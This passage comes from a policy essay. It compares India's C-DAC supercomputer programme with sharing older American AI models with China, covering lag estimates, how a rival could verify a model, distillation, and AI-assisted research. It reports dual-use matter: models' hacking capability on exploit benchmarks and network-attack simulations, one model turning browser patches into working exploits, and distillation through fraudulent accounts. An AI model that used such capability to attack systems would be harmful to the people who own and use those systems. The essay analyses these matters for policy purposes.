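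Imported parts explain much of the speed. C-DAC bought the processors abroad, first from the British company Inmos and later from Intel, and developed the rest of the machine itself. Washington restricted exports of finished supercomputers, but the components for a rough substitute were on sale. In the model's terms, India had a high p and a low C, and the Cray contributed to neither.

Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that the programme cost 370 million rupees and took 300 person-years of work. An advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees, so developing a new computer cost India only about a quarter more than buying one at the top price. With costs that low, almost no second-best offer would have been good enough to discourage development. If C in the illustration fell from 30 to 10, the threshold would rise from 50 to about 83.

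### Did the weaker offer cause the programme?

C-DAC's slide deck *Supercomputing in India* simplifies the history. It says that India planned to buy an American supercomputer, the United States denied the sale and India founded C-DAC, but it leaves out the X-MP/14 that India received. Martin and Raghuram's article calls the Cray a machine "denied to India" but then describes the X-MP that India received. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) says that the United States had refused India a later model, the Cray Y-MP, ten years earlier. The parliamentary answer is the best evidence for the original request because it dates from the time of the negotiations.

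Washington had agreed to the smaller machine by 12 November 1987. India decided to build its own at some point that year, but it is unclear whether it did so before or after it learned exactly which Cray it could have.

Patnaik attributes the decision mainly to delays in getting the X-MP and a firm belief that India could develop the technology itself. He doesn't mention the missing processor as a reason. That fits the earlier evidence from Egypt and Somalia, where interrupted arms deliveries did more damage than weak equipment. India had learned from the long negotiation that another government would decide what it could buy and when.

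The programme also aimed to do much more than replace the machine that Washington had refused. C-DAC's target of 1,000 megaflops was more than twice the peak speed of an X-MP/24. C-DAC worked with more than 20 universities, research laboratories and companies on programs for the PARAM, and trained over 200 scientists and engineers to use it. Patnaik writes proudly that India became the only country outside the United States, Europe and Japan to compete for the next level of speed, which suggests that status mattered too.

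So the weaker offer probably helped to start the programme, mainly by showing how much control came with an American sale. A quick sale of the X-MP/24 on easy terms would have removed one of Patnaik's two reasons and might have delayed C-DAC or reduced its budget. But one extra processor probably would not have stopped India from trying, because the attempt cost little and the government wanted much else from it.

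By 1996 Washington had relaxed its restrictions, and Cray was selling much more advanced machines in India than before. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, accused the United States of wanting to stop India from developing a supercomputer industry. His accusation closely matches Gallini's reasoning, though he also had a competing product to protect. C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by then, four of them abroad.

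The programme continued despite the imports. In 1998 C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, which could do 100 billion calculations a second. This was 100 times the peak of the first PARAM, though only a tenth of the speed C-DAC had hoped to reach by that year. The announcement came just as the United States was again tightening its controls on supercomputer exports to countries like India, which gave Indian officials another reason to keep funding their own machines.

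## How far behind can a shared AI model be and still be worth having?

India had nothing comparable of its own when it accepted the smaller Cray in 1987. China already has its own AI models, many with published weights, so an older American model is worth accepting only if it beats those, and it would have to be much better than the free ones to persuade China to stop building its own. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. An American model one release old would usually have been worth having, but a year-old one would not.

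### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the highest-scoring open-weight model, then found the latest date on which no available model was significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The leading open-weight models in that period were Chinese, so four months is also a rough estimate of China's lag.

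Epoch's standard for catching up is lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older model if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model needed the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. Epoch also warns that it may be understating the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

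*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of two Chinese models with that of earlier American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these two results.

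The estimate fits the other model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, less well. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more subjects. In May 2026, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It treats models like students sitting an exam, where the chance *p* of solving a task depends on the model's ability *θ* and the task's difficulty *δ*:

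p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. By this measure, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had replaced only two weeks earlier, was clearly better than V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

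On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's set included private tests, which developers can't train for. On one of them, which involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 60 percent. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6.

| Source and date | Model | Subject | Lag |
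|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

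The July figures for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The October estimate is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The latest official American evaluation appears to be the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), conducted jointly with Britain in late July. It found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, well below the best American models but did not estimate its lag in months.

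Some of the disagreement comes from how each organisation measures the gap. AISI and CAISI measure the time between two models' releases, while Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks when China's best model is ageing and has not been replaced. This lengthens Epoch's estimate, though its lenient standard for catching up shortens it. The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from the subject tested and whether developers could prepare for the test.

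Comparisons of raw scores are even harder to interpret. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models 3 percent behind, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points on another index, 28 percent fewer than the 65 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Newer American models may explain part of the difference, but a percentage gap also depends on how hard the test is, because all good models score near the top on an easy test.

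### Would a year-old model beat a free one?

The best ECI score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is about 4.7 points and a twelve-month lag is 14. If China is four months behind, a year-old American model would score more than 9 points below China's best model.

Epoch also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months, not four. The lenient standard probably explains much of this mismatch, since an open-weight model could count as having caught up while still scoring a few points lower. If the gap is 8 points, a year-old American model would score 6 points below China's best, and the oldest one worth accepting would be about seven months old.

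Actual releases suggest a similar answer. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scored 158.2. Three days earlier, Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. OpenAI's year-old o3 (147.3) and eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) scored below Kimi K2.6, while its four-month-old GPT-5.2 (153.7) scored above it. However, Epoch's confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 overlap heavily, so GPT-5.2's two-point lead is uncertain.

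A shared model also has to compete on price. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user with routine work might reasonably refuse a slightly better model that costs 70 times as much. If the leader handed over the weights, the rival would pay only for the computing power, but that could still be expensive for a country short of chips.

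### How long does a generation last?

Recent model generations have been short. The table uses Epoch's scores and release dates. It leaves out smaller models and GPT-5.3 Codex, a version of OpenAI's model specialised for programming.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Weeks until the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 12 |
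| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.7 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | |

If a company shared each model on the day it released the next one, the shared model would be four to sixteen weeks old. That is less than the four-month lag Epoch estimates, so the shared model would usually be better than what a rival could download.

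But a model's age doesn't show how far behind the frontier it is. Opus 4.1 was less than four months old when Anthropic replaced it in November 2025, yet it scored 144.7, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which anyone could already download, scored 145.6. The scores were close because Opus 4.1 had been behind OpenAI's best model since its release. A company in second place therefore has less to offer when it shares a model it has replaced.

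The word "generation" can also cover very different offers. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI could have called GPT-4 (126.0), GPT-4.1 (137.6) or o3 (147.3) its previous generation. Less than two weeks earlier, Alibaba had published the weights of a Qwen model that scored 145.8, so only o3 would have been worth taking. When GPT-5.1 came out three months later, it scored no higher than GPT-5, so a rival offered the "previous generation" then would have received a model just as good as the new one.

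### Why the window moves

The oldest model worth sharing depends on how far behind the rival is, and that gap changes over time. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models at three months, and its May 2026 estimate was slightly longer, at four months. For hacking, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

By late November 2026 the lag may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months. Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). These are plausible reasons for a wider gap, but the article doesn't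 explain where the nine-month figure comes from.

If the rival's lag reached nine months, an eight-month-old model would be worth having, but only barely. Restricting a rival's chips therefore lets the leader offer an older model that is still worth having. It also gives the rival another reason to distrust the offer, since the same government would be holding back the rival's developers.

American progress may also speed up. If it doubled to 28 points a year while Chinese progress stayed at 14, the gap would widen by 14 points a year. A six-month-old American model would then become more useful to China, even as China fell further behind.

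The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to measure because companies in both countries may have better models than the ones they sell or publish. Alibaba, for example, keeps the weights of some of its models private. A shared model that beats every Chinese model on the market could still be worse than an unreleased one.

### One transfer or a schedule?

A single transfer loses its value quickly. Suppose OpenAI had given China GPT-5.4 on the day it released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 was 4.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and Chinese developers, improving at 14 points a year, would have closed that gap in about four months.

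They may have needed only half that time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal website, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks, and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 in mid-June, less than eight weeks after the imagined transfer. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 level with the older GPT-5.2, which suggests that the transferred model would have stayed useful for longer. Either way, China would have had better AI for a few months and then no remaining advantage, except for anything it had learned from the model.

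Under a fixed-lag schedule, the leader keeps replacing the shared model so that it stays the same number of months behind the leader's best. If the rival is *R* months behind and the shared model is *L* months behind, a single transfer is useful for about *R − L* months. A schedule instead gives the rival a model *R − L* months ahead of its own for as long as the deal lasts. If the rival is seven months behind and the shared model is two months behind, that lead is five months.

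A schedule also gives the rival a reason to keep its promises, because the leader can withhold later models if the rival breaks them. But the rival then has more to lose from a cut-off, and so more reason to keep its own programme as insurance.

A schedule based on the calendar would be harder for the leader to manipulate than one based on its releases. But if the leader must share the best model it had four months ago, the rival has to know which model that was.

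### Could the rival tell which model it was getting?

A leader could keep its best model secret and pass off an older one as the previous generation. Goldstein and Salib rejected a simple promise to share because of this danger. Even when nobody lies, it can be unclear which model is the previous generation. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and sold Opus 4.7 to the public. The previous generation was Opus 4.6 if Opus 4.7 counted as the current model, but it could have been Opus 4.7 if Mythos Preview did. CAISI later found that Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the newer public model Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent.

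In that case the rival would at least have known that the better model existed. It would have no such warning about an unannounced model.

The rival could check more ordinary claims fairly well. Release dates are public. If the leader was still selling the model it claimed to be sharing, the rival could buy access through an intermediary, ask both copies the same few thousand questions and look for consistent differences. It could also write its own test questions and keep them secret, so that the leader couldn't train a weak model to do well on them.

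A rival can test a model more easily if it has the weights, because it can run any test in private and knows that the model won't change. If it has only API access, the supplier sees its questions and could switch to a weaker model after the test. To guard against this, the rival would have to hide its tests among ordinary requests and keep repeating them.

Safeguards would make some of the results misleading. AISI and CAISI tested American models with certain safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. A rival using the ordinary version would see it refuse hacking tasks and might wrongly conclude that the model was weaker than it is, or that the leader had sent the wrong one.

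Outside evaluators could help with this, because developers sometimes give them models the public can't use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An evaluator could confirm that the shared model was the one it had tested and report how far it was behind the best model it had seen. But AISI is part of the British government and CAISI is part of the American government, and Beijing would be unwise to rely on their word alone. It would want a neutral body or its own inspectors, and American companies might not let those inspectors into their laboratories.

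Even a trusted evaluator can't prove that no better model exists. Inspectors with access to a company's computing records could look for undisclosed large training runs, but the company might have trained the model on computers the inspectors didn't know about.

If a company had secretly held back a better model for a year, its next release might show a suspiciously large jump in ability, but honest progress can produce a similar jump. AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed, and a rival couldn't have told from the scores alone how long either company had had its model.

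The rival could therefore confirm that a shared model was better than its own, but not that it was only one generation behind the leader's newest model. Knowing that the model was better would be enough for a hospital, but a government worried about war may care more about the size of the gap, because it wants to know what the leader could use against it.

Promising a minimum test score would avoid the problem, but the two sides would have to fix the tests in advance, because indexes change. In October 2025 Epoch put the difference between o3 and GPT-5 at about 7 points. In its May 2026 table, the two models are less than 3 points apart, presumably because Epoch recalculated the scores with new results. A promise to stay within 7 points would have become much weaker even though neither model had changed.

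### Where a few months matter

For many tasks, a model only has to be good enough. An office that uses AI to summarise applications or draft letters gains little from a better model once its current one rarely makes mistakes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the programming tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue.

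Medicine may be partly similar. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent on a test of difficult science questions, including biology. But exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model helps treat patients, and reliable measurements of the lag in hospitals or government offices are hard to find. A health ministry might also care more about keeping patients' records on its own computers, which it can do with an open-weight model, than about the lag.

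If a model being a few months behind makes little difference to a task, though, the rival's own models can probably do it too. The leader would find it easiest to share an older model for this kind of work, and the rival would gain the least from it.

Cyber operations are different because a small gap in ability can decide whether an attack works. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, but it did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

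Timing also matters more. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar ones. A country that received only the previous generation would often look for flaws the leader had already fixed, while its own software was exposed to the leader's newest model.

An older model can still do a lot of damage if it can produce attacks faster than defenders deliver updates. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which it put six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

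In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from hostile users. If he is right, refusing to share an older model would delay a capable rival by a few months at most. Defenders could still use those months, so a leader would probably remove as much hacking ability as it could before sharing the model. The rival's own models could already do much of what the shared model could still do.

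## Would an older model help a rival build a newer one?

Chinese engineers learned a lot from the Su-27, but the aircraft couldn't do any of the design work on its replacement. An AI model can write code for its successor, run experiments and produce training text. A rival that received an older model could train its own model on the older model's answers, use it as a research assistant, study its design or train it further on new data. Access to the weights would allow all four uses, while API access would mainly allow the first two.

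### Training on the older model's answers

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to predict the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that these answers now usually come through an API.

In the original, narrower sense of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a probability. A common measure of how far apart the two models are is:

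D = Σ t × ln(t / s)

*t* and *s* are the probabilities the teacher and the student assign to a token, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the teacher assigns the right one a probability of 90 percent. If the student assigns it 50 percent, D is 0.37. D falls to 0.04 when the student reaches 80 percent and to zero at 90 percent, when the student has nothing left to learn from this teacher. D measures only how much the two models differ, so training a student to match a worse teacher would make the student worse.

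An API user normally gets only the tokens the teacher chose. A rival with the weights could calculate the teacher's probability for every possible next token, even in text the student wrote. It could then use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may also be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

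Distillation can work very well when the teacher model is far ahead of the student. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from R1, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares some of their scores on mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
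| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch estimates that distillation saved several times the initial training computation on GPQA and at least a hundred times on MATH. The large difference suggests that much of the gain was specific to mathematics. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation saved several times the initial training computation across a broad range of abilities, but probably less than ten times.

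A shared older model might be only slightly better than China's own, or slightly worse, and controlled experiments suggest that it would then teach much less. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a higher-scoring teacher model may still offer a student model little if it has no knowledge beyond what the student has already seen in training. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) summarises work in which using a larger teacher, or training the teacher for longer, sometimes stopped helping the student or even made it worse.

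But a model's test scores don't reliably predict how well it can teach another model. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared two kinds of teacher for small student models: a larger model trained by the same recipe as the student, and a model with extra training by trial and error. The larger model was ineffective even when it could solve every training problem, while the model with extra training helped even when it couldn't solve any of them.

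A strong teacher can also be hard to learn from if it reasons very differently from the student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring of four teachers helped the student least, apparently for this reason. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that when one teacher was much better than another, its advantage usually outweighed this problem.

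An older American model could therefore be worth learning from even after Chinese models match its scores, because its developer used different data and methods. These experiments mostly used tiny student models, so they are only a rough guide to what a leading laboratory would gain.

Chinese developers have also already collected many answers from American models. In February 2026, according to Fudan University, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch says one of them, MiniMax, may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Official access to an older model would help a company less if it had already trained on a newer model's answers.

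A usage limit wouldn't prevent distillation. If 10,000 office workers each asked ten questions a day and got 1,000-token answers, they would receive 4 billion tokens in 40 working days.

Researchers disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on answers from American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that these answers are very useful early in training a reasoning model but aren't the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories. If both are right, an older model's answers would make only a modest difference.

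### Using the model as a research assistant

Judging by Anthropic's own figures, a few months can make a large difference to how much research a model can do. In September 2026 the company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

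In August, a six-month-old model would have been roughly Opus 4.6, released in early February. With a six-month lag, a rival might therefore miss much of the help that Anthropic's researchers were getting.

But the comparison probably overstates the effect of the lag. If a model does most of a task under close direction, that task doesn't count towards the 26 percent, even though the model saved somebody a lot of time. Anthropic's staff also had six months to develop better tools and learn which tasks to delegate. A rival that received the February model in August could use it more effectively than Anthropic did in February.

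METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, an estimate it also called very uncertain.

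If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. If an older model gave a rival half that benefit, a rival that had been gaining 14 points a year on Epoch's index would gain nearly 20. That would overstate the effect of sharing, because the rival's own models already provide some of this help.

Staff estimates suggest a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. It says they had reported half that a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing.

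Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't yet released when METR reported. A rival that received the previous public release would have been several models behind the one Anthropic's staff were using.

How much research a model can do also depends on how many copies a company can run and how quickly people respond to them. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 Claude agents working on research and engineering tasks at any one time. Few companies could afford that many. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of the code as a bottleneck.

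Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, but if it is right about the risk, a rival with an older model would still lack some of the know-how behind the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the evidence on AI doing AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

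A rival trying to catch up may not need the best research assistant. Much of its work is reproducing what others have done, and older models can already help with that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. Reproducing a secret training method would be harder, because the model would not have the code.

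For research, API access has one large advantage over the weights, because the computing runs on the supplier's chips instead of the rival's. But the supplier could read the rival's code and experimental plans. Chinese laboratories apparently accept some of that risk already, since Anthropic says they use American models to speed up their own AI research. A developer might still keep its most important work off a competitor's computers.

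### What the weights reveal

To run a model from its weights, the recipient has to know its architecture, including how many layers it has and how they fit together. If the model is split into experts, as DeepSeek's V3 is, the recipient can see how many there are and which ones handle each token. The recipient can also observe the calculations inside the model, which an API user can't.

A model's weights don't include the training data, the developer's methods for choosing it, the practice problems used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), or the experiments that failed. These can take much longer to work out than the number of layers. Although DeepSeek released R1's weights, Meta reportedly assembled teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). A set of weights is more like a finished fighter than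 like the licence and technical help from which Chinese factories learned to make the J-11.

Competitors can learn important things about a model without seeing its weights. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but the model's release showed that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch cites a similar case in biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months. By the time a leader shared an older model, rivals would have known for months what it could do.

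Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge spreads faster than the knowledge behind stealth aircraft because it travels through papers, APIs and researchers who change jobs. This is probably true of broad ideas but less true of detailed engineering. Epoch notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They wouldn't have to run so many experiments if they could copy everything they needed.

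### Training the older model further

A recipient with the weights can train the model further on its own data, such as medical records or military reports, to build a specialised system without paying to train a general model from scratch. Even a strong developer may do this for some products. DeepSeek, for example, built some of its smaller reasoning models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

An API customer can adapt a model only if the supplier offers that service, which usually requires uploading examples to the supplier's computers. The supplier keeps the adapted model and can withdraw it. A rival government would be unwise to upload sensitive data on those terms.

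Training the shared model further would help a hospital more than a frontier laboratory. A laboratory already has its own general model, so starting from the shared one would help only if the shared one was better. If the shared model was four months ahead, the laboratory might save about four months once, less the time its engineers needed to adapt their software to an unfamiliar design. The laboratory would still have to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power.

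### Could sharing hurt the rival's developers?

If Chinese customers switched to a shared American model, Chinese developers would lose revenue and user feedback. Customers who used the model through an API would pay fees to a company abroad. If China held the weights, a domestic cloud company could run the model and keep the revenue, but the companies that train models would still lose business. Alibaba, which trains models and runs a cloud service, could offset some of its losses, while an independent developer such as Moonshot or Z.ai couldn't. The independents might therefore lose the most to competition from the shared model, even if they also gained the most from its answers.

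Open-weight models suggest that a strong free model affects competitors' prices more than whether they keep developing. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had been committed to keeping its models private, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Baidu kept making models, though giving one away may have made it harder to earn back the cost of developing it.

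Chinese models have also become popular with American companies that build AI products. Several are among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, although Epoch warns that most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. The leading American developers still grew quickly, but they were selling better models than the Chinese ones, whereas a Chinese developer would be competing with a shared model better than its own.

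Foreign models can also help a domestic developer get started. Sequoia Capital, an investor with an interest in the subject, reports in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that the American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling independently but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. Kimi K2.5 was behind the best American models, but Thinking Machines used it because the law and licence allowed this, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent uses of their models' answers.

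Llama is the closest precedent for giving China an older American model. Chinese companies could download it for free, and DeepSeek used it but kept training its own models. That is good evidence that a free model doesn't eliminate domestic development. But Llama was less capable than the best American models, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a model nearly as good as those.

Running a shared model could also take chips away from training. These would be the supplier's chips if it provides access through an API, and the recipient's if it shares the weights. When the recipient runs the model, only the extra chip use matters, because a hospital that replaced a Chinese model with an American one would have needed chips anyway. The switch would leave the recipient fewer chips for training if the American model needed more chips for the same work or attracted many new users.

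### If computing power is the real limit

Some people argue that an older model would change little because Chinese developers already have the talent and mainly lack chips. Anthropic makes this argument about its own competitors, and Epoch, which has less of a commercial interest, reaches a similar conclusion. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

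Computing power affects the size of the final model, but developers also need it to test new ideas, carry out reinforcement learning and serve customers. Even a company that immediately understood a competitor's new method might need three months to train a model with it, while the competitor kept improving. Anthropic points out that distillation also requires a minimum amount of computing power.

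Know-how can sometimes make up for a large disadvantage in computing power, though. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, although the estimate for o1 is speculative and R1 matched o1 only on some tests. METR's findings also suggest that chips aren't the only limit, because the speed-up at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in the computing power it used for training. But Anthropic already had plenty of chips to run experiments and agents, and a Chinese company with the same model might not.

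A shortage of chips makes anything that saves computing power more valuable. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes it three times as efficient, it can do as much as a rival with three tenths that doesn't use distillation. It is still well behind, but the gap is much smaller. Chinese developers have already gained part of that saving from the answers they collected, so an older model would add only the rest.

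The shortage matters most for API access, because the supplier would provide computing power as well as the model. A usage cap could limit that computing power much more effectively than it could limit distillation. Suppose 30,000 research agents each wrote 50 tokens a second for a fifth of the day. Together they would write about 26 billion tokens a day, or 260 times as many as the 10,000 office workers received. A cap could easily allow the office work while preventing research on that scale. But 2.6 million office workers would use as many tokens as the agents, so a supplier serving a whole country would also have to check who was using the model and for what.

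## What has happened where foreigners were offered weaker or older AI models?

No leading country has yet offered a rival an older AI model in return for restraint. The closest evidence comes from weaker digital products that foreigners received for other reasons, and from 18 days in June 2026 when the US government barred foreigners from the best AI model Anthropic was selling. Most of those foreigners lived in allied or neutral countries. China was one of the countries Washington worried about, but the ban affected Chinese companies less because Anthropic already refused to serve them.

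### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so Netscape made two versions of its web browser. Americans and Canadians could get a version that protected traffic with 128-bit keys, while nearly everyone else got a version limited to 40-bit keys. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try.

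A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find one using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers. Finding a 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 300 trillion trillion (2^88) times as long.

Foreign users soon found ways around the limit. Fortify, a free program from Australia, restored the full key length in export copies of Netscape's browser. Also in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free library of strong encryption that anyone could build into their own software. The German company Brokat sold banks a program that gave full-strength protection to customers with export browsers. The US government lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

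Users wanted a replacement for the export version of Netscape's browser because its encryption was too weak to protect a bank account. Fear of a cut-off had little to do with it, since users had their own copies and Netscape couldn't take them back. A replacement was easy to build because the strong methods were public and a few good programmers could implement them. Few countries could replace a frontier AI model so easily, so export encryption is better evidence of what buyers will put up with than of what they can build.

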